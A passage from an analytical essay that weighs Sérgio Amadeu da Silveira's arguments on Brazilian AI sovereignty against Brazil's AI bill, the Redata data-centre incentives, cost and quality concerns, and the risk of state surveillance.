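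The copyright payments in PL 2338/2023 deal with a narrower question, and Silveira has no known comment on them. They would meet part of his concern, since some money would return to Brazilian writers and musicians. But most of the data he worries about, such as a pupil's marks, a civil servant's chat about holiday leave or a record of bus journeys, are not works under copyright law and have no author to pay. Even where there is an author to pay, the developer would still control the model. A newspaper in Recife could sell its archive to an American developer on good terms, and the developer would still run the model abroad and charge Brazilian schools to use it.

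Payment could even widen the gap, because the largest companies can most easily afford licences. The bill's exception for some non-commercial uses might cover a university consortium. But Silveira also wants companies to use the public frameworks, and the exception would probably not cover them.

### Regulation as one part of sovereignty

Luca Belli, a law professor at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro, takes a view close to Silveira's in *Soberania em Inteligência Artificial* (2024). He argues that regulating the risks of AI is only one of the essential elements of AI sovereignty. His chapter appeared in a book whose editors include Cueva, Mendes and Bioni, so the people behind the bill would have known the argument.

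Bioni, Mendes and Almeida, who defend the bill, put more emphasis on Brazil writing its own rules. In his 2024 article, Silveira also says regulation should strengthen digital sovereignty, but he doubts that rules are enough while foreign companies own the infrastructure.

The index article contains evidence for both sides. In 2024 the Supreme Court blocked the social network X for disobeying its orders, and Elon Musk gave way within weeks. Brazil did not need its own social network for that, which is a good argument for Bioni, Mendes and Almeida. But Silveira and Xiong blame pressure from Big Tech and its allies in Congress for the failure of Bill 2630 on platforms. It is also much easier to block a social network than a cloud company that holds the government's files. A regulator that depends on a company for its email will hesitate to suspend it. Belli's position seems the most sensible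 of the three, because he doesn't expect the bill to do everything or treat it as a distraction.

### The AI plan and the data-centre incentives

Silveira's recent comments on government policy are mostly about what it leaves out. He and Xiong call Brazil's 2024 AI plan a conceptual advance, but say it lacks effective targets for building infrastructure under national control, so Big Tech could absorb the effort.

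In *Soberania e Tecnodiversidade*, which he submitted in August 2025, Silveira criticises the finance ministry's plan to attract data centres. He argues that investors were already coming for the renewable energy and water, and that the government had not produced a plan for data centres to hold public data and serve the universities. He also objects that the "sovereign cloud" of Serpro and Dataprev, two state technology companies, has Big Tech firms as partners.

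The government launched its scheme, Redata, soon afterwards. According to *Brazil's data center expansion plan sparks sustainability concerns* (Santiago, 2025), it offers tax exemptions to Brazilian and foreign companies that build data centres in underserved regions, and the government presented it as a way to strengthen digital sovereignty. Silveira is not known to have commented on the final scheme, but his objection to the plan applies to it. Marques and Oliveira found that sixteen companies control 69% of the data centres in Brazil, and that fourteen of them are multinationals. Building more data centres with the same owners would not change much. The digital rights group Coding Rights similarly predicted in *Política Nacional de Data Centers Eixo Conectividade e Infraestrutura* (2025) that the scheme would make national research even more dependent on foreign companies.

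Others see more use in the incentives. SubData (2026) concedes that data centres in Brazil do not bring sovereignty by themselves, because advanced chips, cloud platforms and critical software remain foreign, but calls them a necessary material step. The Brazilian Computer Society (SBC, 2026) recommends that the research spending Redata requires from companies in return for tax breaks go towards the national network of supercomputing centres. This would use private money to fund some of the public computing Silveira wants, and is more practical than opposing the incentives outright.

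Congress had still not settled the matter in August 2026, when the industry association Brasscom, in its *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026), urged the government, both houses and the states to resolve it. That month Lula said that Brazil was ready for the age of AI but was not trying to compete with the United States or China, according to Abrão (2026) in *Lula defende soberania digital e diz que Brasil está pronto*. Serpro's position was similarly moderate. The programme for its November conference discussed reducing dependence without necessarily giving up foreign suppliers, according to Lobato (2026) in *Serpro debate soberania em inteligência artificial e os desafios da autonomia tecnológica*.

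### Cost, quality and surveillance

Silveira admits that his programme would cost more in the short run. In the September 2023 essay he imagines an official saying that the cloud is cheaper, agrees, and asks whether it would not be worth trying to reverse this over the medium and long term. In his academic chapter he likewise concedes that the platforms' AI frameworks are cheaper and better, and says that this discourages local ones. This is the usual argument for protecting a young industry, and its usual weakness is that the protection may never end, while patients and pupils have to use the worse product in the meantime.

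One of his two replies on quality is that Brazil should build smaller models that suit local needs and do not require enormous databases, rather than copy the largest AI companies. But in the 2025 essay he writes that current AI systems can only do the specific tasks developers trained them to do. That was already a poor description of the leading chatbots, which could draft a contract, correct code and explain a blood test. A collection of small models is harder to justify if one large model can serve every ministry.

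He also replies that quality depends on what a culture values. He describes indigenous technologists who worked with their elders to build algorithms around kinship systems. The results scored well for diversity and complexity but badly for speed, which the community did not care about. A court with millions of pending cases, however, does care about speed. Open models that Brazil could run on its own machines look like a reasonable compromise, but Silveira is wary of them too, because he thinks Big Tech uses them to draw developers into its infrastructure.

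Silveira has no full answer to the objection about state surveillance, which is that data Amazon cannot hand to the US government may be easier for the Brazilian government to search. He knows that Brazilian governments abuse data. In the 2024 article, he condemns the state of Paraná for collecting children's biometric data to take school attendance by facial recognition, which keeping the data on Brazilian servers would not have prevented.

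His closest reply is in the 2025 essay, where he proposes federated data stores, privacy built into the design of systems, and federated learning, which trains a model on data where it is already stored instead of gathering it in one place. He also welcomes the idea of "popular sovereignty" from the homeless workers' movement MTST, which would give power to communities as well as the state. Federated storage would avoid creating one enormous database for the police to search, but they could still make the same request to each store, so his proposal would also need strict legal limits on the state's access. PL 2338/2023 contains a few, including a ban on universal scoring of citizens by the state.
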